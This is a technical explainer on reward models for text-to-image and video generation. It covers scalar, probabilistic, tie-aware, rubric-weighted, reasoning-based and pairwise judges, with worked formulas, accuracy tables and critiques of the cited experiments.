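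Su and colleagues report that HPSv3 understands images less well than the VLM it came from. They compared it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and HPSv3 scored 16.6 points lower on Winoground, a test with captions that put the same things in different arrangements. But HPSv3 was built on a VLM from a different generation, so some of that gap may come from the difference between the two VLMs rather than damage from preference training.

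The general finding still holds, because Su and colleagues also fine-tuned a VLM themselves. They trained Qwen3-2B with a scalar head on ImageRewardDB, and its visual understanding fell steeply as it learned to predict preferences. Updating only the last four layers preserved slightly more of that understanding, as did low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, but both methods made the model worse at predicting preferences. Averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with the original weights didn't help at all. Training a VLM through a scalar head on ordinary preference pairs can therefore erase some of the knowledge the head draws on.

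### HPSv3: a score with a margin of error

HPSv3 scores each image with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. (Ma and colleagues write the latter as σ, but σ already stands for the sigmoid function here.) The last layers of its MLP head output both numbers, and the model treats the image's score as a random draw from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and spread. The probability that people prefer image 1 is then the Bradley–Terry probability, averaged over all the values that the two scores could take:

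P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = ∬ σ(r₁ − r₂) N(r₁ | μ₁, s₁) N(r₂ | μ₂, s₂) dr₁ dr₂

Only the difference r₁ − r₂ matters. The difference between two independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂², so the double integral reduces to a single one. It has no exact solution in elementary functions, but a standard approximation shows how it behaves:

P ≈ σ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + π(s₁² + s₂²)/8) )

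Uncertainty shrinks the effective gap between the scores. If two images' mean scores differ by 2 and there is no uncertainty, the model gives the higher-scoring image an 88% chance of being preferred, as in the plain Bradley–Terry model. The chance falls to 82% if both standard deviations are 1, and to 73% if both are 2.

The loss is again the negative log-likelihood. In this example, a fully certain model has a loss of 0.13 when annotators agree with it and 2.13 when they don't, while a model with standard deviations of 2 has losses of 0.31 and 1.31. The certain model has the lower average loss if people choose the higher-scored image 95% of the time (0.23 against 0.36), but the higher average loss if they choose it only 70% of the time (0.73 against 0.61). Training therefore raises the standard deviation for images where annotators' choices are hard to predict.

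A separate standard deviation lets the model predict that an unusual image is good on average and also that people will disagree about it. For a single pair, moving the two means closer together would have the same effect as a larger standard deviation. But each image's mean has to fit every comparison the image takes part in, and what the network learns from one image also affects the means it predicts for similar images.

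A related idea is much older. Under the Thurstone model, from the 1920s, the perceived quality of each item is its true score plus Gaussian noise. Liu, Yang and colleagues use it for their own reward model, and for clean images it gives

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(2u²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and u is the standard deviation of the noise. Here u is the same for all images, whereas HPSv3 estimates a separate value for each. Liu, Yang and colleagues set u to 0.1, so a score gap of just 0.1 already means a 76% preference. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that takes a gap of about 1.15. Scores from different reward models can't simply be compared or averaged, because the size of one point depends on such choices.

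HPSv3 uses the standard deviation only during training. The example on the code page takes the mean, μ, as the score and discards the rest, so an image with a mean of 9 and a large uncertainty ranks above one with a mean of 8.9 and a small uncertainty.

In the table above, it adds between 0.1 and 2.2 points of accuracy, with the largest gain on Pick-a-Pic, where each label records one user's choice. The gain is only 0.6 points on HPDv3, perhaps because Ma and colleagues had already discarded most contested pairs from their new annotations. HPSv3++ returns to the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

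HPSv3 took far more computation to train than the models of 2023. Ma and colleagues updated every parameter over two passes through 1.5 million pairs, using 48 A800 GPUs and 384 pairs per step. They resized the training images to 448 by 448 pixels. A 1024 by 1024 image keeps about a fifth of its pixels at that size, so the resized images lost some of the fine texture that annotators saw.

### HPSv3++: a score that also depends on the generator

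All the models so far compute the score from the prompt and the image alone. HPSv3++ also uses an estimate of the generator's capability and a measure of how far the generator's policy-gradient training has progressed. A small network, the capability encoder, estimates capability from the image features, and the person running the training supplies its progress as a number between 0 and 1. Both inputs adjust the head, a three-layer MLP, through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which rescales and shifts the head's internal values. The backbone is now Qwen3-VL-8B.

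A scalar model tends to give unfamiliar images similar scores, even when people can tell them apart. HPSv3 was not originally trained on images from Qwen-Image, and its scores for Qwen-Image outputs from the same prompt had an average standard deviation of 2.79. Further training on 191,000 comparisons of Qwen-Image outputs raised that to 5.63. On images from the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5, which HPSv3 had already been trained on, the spread barely changed, from 3.53 to 3.65. A one-point gap may therefore represent a larger difference in quality for a new generator than for an old one.

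To teach the model about new images without losing what it knew, this further training uses gradient projection. At each step, it computes one gradient from the new pairs and another from the old HPDv3 pairs. If the two conflict, meaning their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

g = g_new − ( g_new · g_old / ‖g_old‖² ) g_old

This worked fairly well. Accuracy on the new aesthetic comparisons rose from 67.2% to 74.7%, while accuracy on HPDv3 fell only from 77.6% to 76.5%. The same experiments showed that a newer VLM backbone can make a scalar model worse at judging newer images. Moving HPSv3 from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL had raised its HPDv3 accuracy slightly but lowered its accuracy on the new aesthetic comparisons by seven points.

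A second training stage adds the two extra inputs and rewards the model for spreading its scores out, most of all for strong generators late in their training. For Stable Diffusion XL, raising only the progress number from 0 to 1 on the same images increases the average spread from 1.24 to 1.60.

A larger spread does not by itself help the generator learn. The policy-gradient method in these experiments, Flow-GRPO, generates a group of images for one prompt and converts their rewards R into relative advantages. Xu, Gao and colleagues, who build on the same method, give the formula:

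A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every gap in the group doubles, so does the standard deviation, and the advantages stay the same. The extra inputs can help only if they change the order of the images or the relative sizes of the gaps. On 100 prompts, 12 annotators preferred the Qwen-Image model trained with HPSv3++ to the one trained with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons. But the two reward models also differ in backbone and training data, so this result doesn't show that the extra inputs caused the improvement.

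### Should a model learn from comparisons or from grades?

Any of these architectures can also learn from grades. If an annotator gave image x a grade y, the usual regression loss is the squared error:

L = ( r(x, c) − y )²

Training the model to predict annotators' grades fixes the zero point that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves open. A predicted 4 means that annotators would probably give the image about a 4, on any prompt. But grades are coarse, so two images can both deserve a 4 even though nearly everyone would prefer one of them.

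The best controlled test comes from the work behind VideoReward, *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The same annotators compared pairs of videos and graded each video from 1 to 5 on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. The team then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the comparisons and other reward models on the grades, using increasing amounts of the data, and tested them on videos for new prompts. Both kinds improved with more data, and the Bradley–Terry model was more accurate at every size. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of the grades, since annotators could still choose between videos they had graded the same.

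The test favours Bradley–Terry because it measures accuracy by whether a model puts pairs in the order people chose, which is what the Bradley–Terry loss trains for. Regression also trains the model to get the overall level of the scores right. Bradley–Terry may also have had more labels. Each video appears in more than three pairs on average, so the comparisons outnumbered the grades if annotators graded each video only once. Neither point is enough to dismiss the result, which held at every data size, but the experiment measured how well a model ranks videos, not how well a generator learns from it.

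Xu, Gao and colleagues tested the latter for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL and found the opposite. They compared two reward models with the same VLM architecture, and the one trained on grades led the generator to produce images with finer texture and fewer artefacts. They then trained all their VLM-based reward models on grades.

They describe the test as isolating the training method, because both datasets drew on the same pool of generators and focused on aesthetics and texture. But the annotators followed different instructions:

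| | VideoReward test | Qwen-Image-2.0-RL test |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Comparisons and grades of the same videos | Two separately collected image datasets |
| Instructions to annotators | Same three criteria for both kinds of label | Different for comparisons and grades |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Look of the images after training the generator |
| Evidence | Accuracy at a range of data sizes | Sample pictures |
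| Better result | Comparisons | Grades |

Annotators who graded images were instructed to assess material texture and to look for signs of AI generation such as "unnatural smoothing or texture repetition". Texture came only third in the comparison instructions. A reward model trained on the grades therefore had more direct information about the qualities in which its images turned out better. The grading prompts also came from descriptions of high-quality portrait photographs. Either difference could have produced the result without any contribution from the regression loss.

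Xu, Gao and colleagues credit the extra information grades contain about the overall level of quality. That explanation doesn't fit well with their training method, because the advantage formula subtracts the group mean, which cancels out this level. Grades could still help indirectly, for example by teaching the model more sensible gaps between images' scores.

The way the score is computed may also have mattered. The grade-trained model's score is a weighted average of the grades 1 to 5, so it can't leave that range. If the comparison-trained model used the same readout, the Bradley–Terry loss may have pushed its scores towards 1 and 5, as it did for Bai and colleagues. Several good images for one prompt could then all score close to 5, which would make them hard to tell apart. VideoReward's linear head doesn't restrict scores to a fixed range.

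On present evidence, comparisons are better for learning to rank outputs. The Qwen result is a reason to test a reward model by training a generator with it, but it doesn't establish that regression is the better loss. Establishing that would require combining the two experiments by collecting both kinds of label for the same images under the same instructions, then training generators and comparing their outputs in a blind human vote.

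### Bradley–Terry with ties

Annotators often can't choose between two outputs, and the plain Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for that. PickScore treats a tie as a 50% preference for each image. Liu, Liu and colleagues use an extension from the 1960s that makes a tie a third outcome with its own probability. Write a = exp(r_A) and b = exp(r_B) for the exponentiated scores. Then

P(A preferred) = a / (a + θb)

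P(B preferred) = b / (b + θa)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / ( (a + θb)(b + θa) )

The parameter θ > 1 sets how common ties are. If θ were 1, ties would have zero probability and the formulas would reduce to the ordinary model.

The VideoReward paper prints the formula for "A preferred" incorrectly, as a / (b + θa), while its formula for B is right. With the misprint, a far better A would win with probability only 1/θ, and the three probabilities wouldn't add up to 1. The error is easy to miss because the misprinted and correct formulas agree when the scores are equal.

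Liu, Liu and colleagues chose θ = 5 by experiment. If two videos have equal scores, then a = b, and each wins with probability 1/6. The remaining two thirds is the chance of a tie. If A leads by 2, then a/b = e² ≈ 7.39, which gives:

| Score gap (A minus B) | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The first formula equals σ(r_A − r_B − ln θ), so A must score ln θ higher than B, about 1.61 points when θ = 5, to have a 50% chance of winning outright. When the scores are equal, the chance of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so a developer could also choose θ to match how often annotators declare ties between outputs of similar quality.

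With the extension, training pushes clear winners further ahead and pulls tied outputs closer together. Suppose A leads by 2 and people preferred A. The plain model gives this outcome a probability of 88%, so it pushes the scores apart with a strength of only 0.12. With ties included, the probability is 60% and the push is 0.40. If people called the same pair a tie, the extended model pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.57, compared with 0.38 under PickScore's 50% rule.

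Liu, Liu and colleagues saw this pattern on their validation videos. The plain model often assigned large score gaps to pairs that people considered tied. The extended model kept the gap near zero for most ties and still separated the clear wins. When a reward model trains a generator, a large gap between two equally good videos pushes the generator towards a difference that people don't care about. Some of the improvement may come from training on the ties, since the standard Bradley–Terry loss learns only from pairs with a winner. A comparison with PickScore's 50% rule, which also uses the ties, would show how much the third outcome adds.

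## How does a generative model produce a score?

A generative model has no scoring head, so its score comes from the VLM's ordinary output. The score can be the probability of the word "yes", an average over the possible grades, or the grade or verdict in a written judgement.

### The probability of "yes"

For each token v in its vocabulary, a VLM computes a number ℓ_v, the token's logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

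P(v) = exp(ℓ_v) / Σ exp(ℓ_u), with the sum over all tokens u

If the input is an image and a yes/no question about it, the probability of "yes" can serve as the score. Lin, Pathak and colleagues made this a standard way to check whether an image matches its prompt when they introduced VQAScore in 2024. Their method puts the whole prompt into one question, such as "Does this image show a dog left of a cat?" It needs no preference data, only a VLM that can answer questions about images. Unlike CLIP, the VLM processes the image and the text together, so the answer can depend on which animal is on the left.

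The probability of "yes" contains more information than the answer itself. If the probability is 0.93 for one image and 0.58 for another, the VLM would answer "yes" for both, but the first image still gets a higher score.

But an image can match its prompt well without being the one people prefer. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested VQAScore on the HPD v2 test set, where it predicted 69.7% of human choices. HPSv2, which was trained on HPD v2's training data, predicted 83.3%. On their newer test set, MonetBench, the two did about equally well, with 56.5% for VQAScore and 55.6% for HPSv2. VQAScore also gives one probability for the whole prompt, so a low score doesn't show which requested detail is missing.

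### An average over the possible grades

For overall quality, the score can be the probability-weighted average of the grades from 1 to 5, as in the graders for Qwen-Image-2.0. With q(s) as the probability of grade s, rescaled so that the five add up to 1, this expected grade is

μ = Σ s · q(s)

This readout comes from Q-Align, a model for rating image quality. It was trained on numerical ratings converted into levels such as "good" and "fair", and it computes a score from the probabilities of those words.

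Here are two images for which 4 is the most likely grade:

| | q(3) | q(4) | q(5) | Most likely grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Image B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |

If the VLM writes its most likely grade, both images get a 4 and the difference is lost. If it samples the grade instead, B scores higher only 36% of the time, A scores higher 20% of the time, and they tie 44% of the time. B's expected grade is always 0.2 higher than A's.

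Ties like these are common in practice. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) had an untrained VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, score images one at a time on MMRB2, a recent benchmark of human preferences. It scored the preferred image higher in only 26.5% of pairs. Counting each tie as half a success raises its accuracy to 58.0%, which implies that about 63% of the pairs were ties. When Jin and colleagues trained Z-Reward, using the expected grade instead of the written one improved accuracy under both training methods they tried.

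The average still discards the spread of q(s). An image with a 50% chance of a 3 and a 50% chance of a 5 also scores 4.0, although its quality is much less certain than A's. The spread also may not match how much people disagree. Jin and colleagues point to DeQA, an earlier image-quality model that learned from the distribution of annotators' scores, but training this way requires several people to grade every image.

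### UnifiedReward: verdicts in words

A model that writes its judgements can handle many tasks, because the instruction can specify what to judge and how to answer. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM, UnifiedReward, on about 236,000 judgements of generated images, generated videos, and answers to questions about images and videos. The model can grade one output or compare two. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, computed only on the answer.

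UnifiedReward answers every comparison in the same form, "image X is better than image Y". Its grades keep the format and scale of each source dataset, with the instructions adjusted to fit, so a grade can be interpreted only alongside the instruction that produced it. For images from the EvalMuse dataset, the answer includes both an overall score and a list of which requested elements are present.

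Wang, Zang and colleagues use UnifiedReward's comparisons and grades together to build preference pairs for training a generator. UnifiedReward compares eight images for one prompt in four pairs, which gives four winners and four losers. It then grades all eight, and the highest-graded winner and lowest-graded loser form the final pair. The comparisons can separate images that would get the same grade, and the grades make it possible to rank images that UnifiedReward never compared directly.

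### UnifiedReward-Think: reasoning before the verdict

UnifiedReward's explanations are short or absent. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a successor, UnifiedReward-Think, that reasons at length about several aspects of quality before it gives a verdict. Few datasets contain such reasoning, so they obtained it from models in three stages:

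1. **Cold start.** GPT-4o writes reasoning and a verdict for a small set of image pairs. The team keeps the cases where the verdict matches the human choice and trains the reward model to imitate them, mainly to teach it the format.
2. **Rejection sampling.** The reward model reasons about a much larger collection of human preferences. The team again keeps the outputs with correct verdicts and trains on them.
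3. **Reinforcement learning.** The pairs that the model got wrong go into group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the language-model method from which Flow-GRPO was adapted.

In the GRPO stage, the model writes several responses for each pair. A response earns one point for the correct format and one point for the correct verdict. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages with the same formula as Flow-GRPO. Suppose four responses have the right format but only one has the right verdict. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 2, which gives advantages of −0.58 for the three wrong responses and +1.73 for the correct one. Training makes the correct response more likely, including the reasoning that led to it. If all four verdicts are wrong, the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair about which image is better.

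None of these stages checks whether the reasoning is sound. A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a random guess is right half the time, and a faulty argument that reaches the right verdict still counts as a success. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is accurate.

Wang, Li and colleagues report that reasoning made the verdicts more accurate, but that the trained model also beat earlier reward models when it gave its verdict without writing any reasoning. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training and not require the model to write a long explanation each time.

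### RationalRewards: explaining choices that people already made

GPT-4o often disagrees with human preferences, and the UnifiedReward-Think recipe discards those cases. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, instead tell the teacher model which image people preferred and ask it to explain why. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the prompt, both images and the human preference. It writes a justification and scores both images from 1 to 4 on each of several aspects, including faithfulness to the prompt, physical and visual quality, and the rendering of text.
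2. The teacher receives the same images and its own rationale, but not the human preference, and has to predict the preference. The team keeps the rationale only if the prediction is right, which happens about 72% of the time.
3. A smaller student, Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to write these rationales and scores from the prompt and images alone.

The justification for this procedure is a bound from probability theory. Write x for the prompt and the two images, y for the human preference and z for the rationale. Let q be the distribution of rationales that the teacher writes when it knows the preference, and P the student's distribution. Then

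log P(y | x) ≥ E[ log P(y | x, z) ] − KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x) )

where the expectation is over rationales from q. The left-hand side measures how well the student predicts human preferences, so raising the right-hand side raises a guaranteed minimum for it. The first term is high when the rationale makes the preference easy to predict, which is what the filter selects for. The second term is small when the student, without knowing the preference, writes rationales similar to the teacher's.

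The filter checks that a rationale supports the preference, but not that it describes the images correctly. The template also has the teacher name a winner for each aspect. If the rationale still includes these winners during the check, the teacher can recover the preference from them without looking at the images.

RationalRewards must also grade single images, and Wang, Wei and colleagues found that a model trained only on comparisons often fails at this. They therefore have the teacher grade each image separately, with the rationale from the comparison as a hint, and train the student on these grades as well. The grades can include decimals, which reduces ties.

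The training data comes from about 50,000 text-to-image pairs and 30,000 image-editing pairs. This table gives the share of human choices that each model predicted on two text-to-image tests:

| Model | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 59.4% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the teacher's judgements without known preferences | 57.4% | 59.3% |
| RationalRewards, based on Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.2% | 69.8% |
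| Qwen3-VL-32B, the teacher | 64.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 73.1% |

The model in the second row was trained with the same teacher and the same amount of data as RationalRewards, so the gains come from the known preferences and the filtering, not merely from copying a larger model. Wang, Wei and colleagues describe RationalRewards as competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is true on GenAI-Bench, but it is six points behind on MMRB2.

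RationalRewards was also used to train the generator FLUX.1-dev, which was then tested on UniGenBench++, a benchmark covering ten skills. The published overall score rose from 61.0 to 70.3. The score before training equals the average of the ten category scores, but the average after training is only 67.9, which makes the gain about seven points rather than nine. RationalRewards still comes first by this average, since training with an untrained Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge gives 64.6 and training with a scalar reward, MultiReward, gives 60.1.

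A written critique can also improve an image without further training of the generator. If RationalRewards scores an image below 3 on any aspect, it produces a revised prompt, and the generator runs again with that prompt. A single number could trigger another attempt, but it wouldn't show what to change. On the image-editing benchmark ImgEdit, one round of prompt revision raised the score of FLUX.1 Kontext from 3.52 to 4.01, while training the same generator with RationalRewards raised it to 3.84.

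### VisionReward: a checklist with learned weights

A yes/no checklist can also have learned weights, which people can inspect. For VisionReward, Xu, Huang and colleagues divided image quality into 61 yes/no questions and video quality into 64. Annotators chose from graded options, and the team converted each choice into several yes/no answers. The options for clarity range from "very clear" to "completely blurry". An image rated "clear" gets a "no" for "Is the image very clear?" and a "yes" for the three less demanding questions about clarity. The 48,000 images yielded about three million answers.

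The team fine-tuned a VLM to answer the questions, with one exception. For the question of whether the image shows what the prompt describes, they used VQAScore. If aᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the reward is a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢ aᵢ

The weights come from human comparisons. For images A and B, the model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ wᵢ (aᵢᴬ − aᵢᴮ) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a very simple score. Only the weights change at this stage, so training needs few comparisons. Accuracy on the HPD v2 test was 77.6% with 200 training pairs and 81.3% with 4,000, and doubling the 4,000 pairs brought no improvement. The final model reached 81.7%, slightly below HPSv2's 83.3%. On MonetBench it scored 59.5%, against 57.6% for PickScore, the best of the scalar models tested there.

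### AutoRubric-T2I: rules written by a model

VisionReward depends on a list of questions that people wrote and on millions of human answers. Kao and colleagues replace both with existing VLMs. They show Gemini 3 Flash pairs of images, along with the human choice, and ask it to explain the choice and extract general rules. A VLM judge then checks each image against each rule, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼ · P("yes" | rule j, prompt, image)

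Because the formula uses the probability of "yes", it can distinguish images that satisfy a rule clearly from images that barely satisfy it.

Kao and colleagues learn the weights with the same kind of regression as VisionReward, but add an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, that pushes the weights of redundant rules to exactly zero. (The published loss is missing a minus sign, and as written would train the model to favour the rejected image.) They then look for pairs that the current rules rank incorrectly, ask Gemini what the rules missed, and add the resulting rules to the pool. The process runs for ten rounds and keeps about 20 rules.

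Both teams remove negative weights. With a negative weight, satisfying a desirable criterion would lower the score. Regression can produce such weights even when every criterion is associated with better images, because the criteria overlap.

AutoRubric-T2I found useful general criteria from only 256 training pairs. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, it predicted 62.5% of human choices on MMRB2, compared with 59.4% for both HPSv3 and the same VLM comparing the two images directly. On HPSv3's own test data, it reached only 63.9%, compared with 74.0% for HPSv3, which had the advantage of learning from over a million comparisons of similar images.

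### What the weights reveal, and what they miss

Explicit weights let a developer see what a reward model favours before using it. In VisionReward's image model, matching the prompt has a weight of 2.35, which is more than all the other weights combined. The question "Is the image not empty?" has the next highest weight, 0.58, but nearly every image passes that test, so it seldom affects a ranking. Of the 60 questions with published results, 27 have a weight of zero.

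One AutoRubric-T2I rule, learned from HPSv3's training data, has the judge "prioritize compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy" when an image looks much better. This rule has a weight of 0.76, while the rule that an image should include all the requested objects has a weight of only 0.50. A developer who notices this bias in AutoRubric-T2I can delete the rule. HPSv3 may have learned a similar bias from the same data, but a developer can't find it by reading the network's parameters.

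Separate scores also help with choosing training pairs. Xu, Huang and colleagues keep a pair only if one output is at least as good as the other on every dimension, so that the generator doesn't learn to trade one quality for another. Training a video generator on pairs chosen by total score lowered its score for matching the prompt from 1.733 to 1.697, while the stricter selection raised it to 1.766. VisionReward itself produced these scores, so they don't confirm that people would see the same improvement.

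The formula is transparent, but the answers it uses come from an opaque network and can be wrong. VisionReward answered "Are the human hands essentially correct?" accurately for only 26% of test images, much worse than guessing. That question has a weight of zero, so the errors don't affect the total score, but most hand defects have little or no effect on it either.

A rule can also look more sensible than it is. The most heavily weighted rule in one AutoRubric-T2I set concerns the texture of well-known objects, "such as the brushed stainless steel of a DeLorean". The judge is told to answer "yes" whenever a rule mentions something the prompt doesn't request, so for most prompts this rule probably adds almost the same amount to every image's score. Other rules rank one kind of failure above another, which makes little sense as a yes/no question about a single image.

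A weighted sum has limits even when every answer is right. Enough points for lighting and composition can outweigh a missing object, because no single failure forces a low score. The weights are also the same for every prompt, although legible text matters more on a poster than in a landscape. Kao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest learning weights that depend on the prompt.

### Z-Reward: keeping the judgement without the reasoning

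Long reasoning adds time and compute to each score. Z-Reward aims to keep the benefits of reasoning without this overhead. Jin and colleagues train a large teacher model that reasons before it scores, then train a smaller student model to give the teacher's scores immediately.

The teacher is Qwen3.5-27B. For a given prompt, image and quality dimension, it writes its reasoning and then produces a probability for each possible grade. The score is the expected grade μ. The training data consists of pairs of images for the same prompt, each with a human grade ŝ. The teacher produces several responses for each image, and each response earns two rewards. The first measures how close the score is to the human grade:

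r_point = 1 − |μ − ŝ| / (S_max − S_min)

The second compares the difference between the two images' scores with the difference between their human grades:

r_gap = 1 − |(μ_A − μ_B) − (ŝ_A − ŝ_B)| / (S_max − S_min)

averaged over all the responses for the other image. Suppose annotators gave A a 4.5 and B a 3.5, while the teacher's scores are 4.2 and 3.6. On a scale from 1 to 5, A's response earns a first reward of 1 − 0.3/4 = 0.925. The teacher's gap is 0.6 instead of 1.0, so the second reward is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90. GRPO uses a weighted sum of the two to make the more successful reasoning more likely.

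GRPO alone is slow to teach the model the annotators' scale, since it only reinforces the better responses among those the model happens to produce. Jin and colleagues therefore add two losses that act directly on the grade probabilities. One is the cross-entropy −log q(ŝ), which raises the probability of the human grade. The other is the error in the score gap. They call the combination Group-wise Direct Score Optimization (GDSO):

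L = L_GRPO + α₁ L_grade + α₂ L_gap

Each part compensates for a weakness in the others. If the human grade is 4, the cross-entropy depends only on q(4), so it is the same whether the remaining probability is on 5 or 1. The terms that use the expected grade distinguish these cases. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the gap loss has a definite target. In the example, it falls until the scores are 1.0 apart and rises if they move further apart.

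The student is Qwen3.5-9B. It receives the same prompt, image and dimension as the teacher, but predicts the grade probabilities without writing any reasoning. Training minimises the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution q_T to the student's distribution q_S:

KL( q_T ‖ q_S ) = Σ q_T(s) log( q_T(s) / q_S(s) )

In the earlier table, images A and B both have a 0.6 probability of a 4. If the teacher outputs B's distribution and the student outputs A's, a loss based only on grade 4 would be the same as if the student had matched the teacher exactly. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.05, so the student still learns to move some probability from 3 to 5. This stage needs no human grades, only prompts and images for the teacher to score.

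Jin and colleagues tested the models on images graded by several annotators each. The table gives preference accuracy on pairs where the human scores differ:

| Training method | Writes reasoning before scoring? | 27B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.4% | 65.6% |
| Direct fine-tuning on human grades | No | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| GRPO | Yes | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| GDSO | Yes | 89.6% | 84.0% |
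| Distillation from the 27B GDSO teacher | No | – | 88.6% |

The student scores within one point of a teacher three times its size, and 14 points above the same 9B model fine-tuned directly. Most of the errors are on pairs with similar human scores. When the human scores differ by more than half a point, the teacher is right on 98.9% of pairs and the student on 98.0%.

Jin and colleagues also tried teaching the 9B model to reason like the teacher. The model wrote its own reasoning, and the teacher's token probabilities determined which parts training reinforced. This reached 83.1%, which was lower than the result from copying the teacher's scores.

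These results come from an internal test set whose images were graded for the same project as the training data. They show how well each method learns one company's rubric, and can't be compared with accuracies on public benchmarks. The test also doesn't include HPSv3 or other published models in their original form.

### When reasoning doesn't help

Small models seem to benefit less from written reasoning. Jin and colleagues trained another 9B model in the style of RewardDance, using explanations that a larger model had written to fit the known grades. It reached 78.2% accuracy without reasoning when scoring, slightly more than the 77.0% of the 9B model that learned to reason through GRPO. At 27B, the GRPO model was more accurate, with 86.0% against 84.3%. Jin and colleagues suggest that the 9B model doesn't reason well enough to discover useful arguments through trial and error.

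Training on explanations from another model can also make some results worse. The RewardDance-style 9B model was better than direct fine-tuning at picking the preferred image, but the rank correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.49 to 0.43. In the RationalRewards experiments, training Qwen3-VL-8B to copy the larger model's judgements without known preferences lowered its MMRB2 score by two points, although it improved results on the other four tests.

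Even in Z-Reward's teacher, the reasoning doesn't always determine the score. The direct losses can train the model to produce the right grade regardless of the reasoning before it, and Jin and colleagues found a weak connection between the two in a minority of cases. A developer who reads the reasoning to find out why an image scored badly may therefore get the wrong answer.

It is also unclear how much of the student's accuracy depends on the teacher's reasoning. The gains could instead come from the teacher's larger size, from training on full distributions rather than single grades, or from the extra losses used to train the teacher. Distilling a 27B teacher trained with the same direct losses but without reasoning into the same 9B student would separate the effect of reasoning from the others. Jin and colleagues don't report that comparison.

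## How does a pairwise model compare two outputs, and how does a verdict become a reward?

A pairwise model takes the prompt and both images as a single input. In a VLM, the tokens of both images form one sequence, so attention can relate the hands in one image to the hands in the other before the model gives a verdict. A pointwise model scores each image separately, so differences smaller than the error in its scores are lost. For example, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B in the AutoRubric-T2I tests scored most pairs as ties.

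*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better a model chooses images when it compares them directly. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the best of eight Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium images for each of 256 prompts, and its choices were rated with HPSv2.1, a version of HPSv2, on a scale where a random pick earns 0% and the best of the eight earns 100%. Grading the images one at a time reached 43.1%, while comparing every pair in both orders reached 64.2%. On another set of images, judged by human ratings, the figures were 31.0% and 38.0%. Comparing each pair only once, in a fixed order, reached 47.7% on the first set and 30.7% on the second, so most of the benefit depended on using both orders.

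A pairwise model can't score one output alone, so a developer can't use it to filter a dataset by a fixed cut-off. Ranking a large group can also take many comparisons. Bai and colleagues avoid both problems by using pairs only in training. Their model writes several separate evaluations of the preferred image and several of the rejected one, and the training method pools all the rewards into one group before computing advantages.

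### Order bias

VLMs often favour an image because of its place in the input. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) reshuffled images in tasks where their order shouldn't matter. For most open models, nearly 30% of the answers differed between the best and worst shuffles.

Chang and colleagues tested five open models on 729 pairs from MJ-Bench, a benchmark of image pairs with human preferences. The table shows how often each model picked the image that people preferred:

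| Model | Preferred image shown first | Preferred image shown second | One random order | Both orders combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.6% | 45.1% | 65.8% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.6% | 57.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.4% | 43.3% | 64.8% | 70.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 83.2% | 49.7% | 66.4% | 69.4% |
| UnifiedReward, 7B | 68.4% | 61.0% | 64.7% | 64.5% |

UnifiedReward, the only one of the five trained as a reward model, has the smallest gap between the two positions. *VisionQ* (2026), which tests judges on comparing the outputs of computer-vision methods, also found that training on comparisons makes a judge less dependent on position. When the researchers moved every output by one position, the base model's answer followed the output on 37% of questions and the trained judge's on 58%, so many of the trained judge's answers still depended on position.

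The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. Suppose the model's real preference for A over B, in log-odds, is d, and the first position adds a bonus b. The log-odds for A are then

z₁ = d + b, with A shown first

z₂ = d − b, with A shown second

and their sum is 2d, which no longer contains the bonus. With d = 0.4 and b = 1, the model gives A an 80% chance when A comes first, but only 35% when A comes second. Counting votes gives one each, a tie. Adding the log-odds gives 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, which favours A. The cancellation is exact only if the bonus is the same in both orders.

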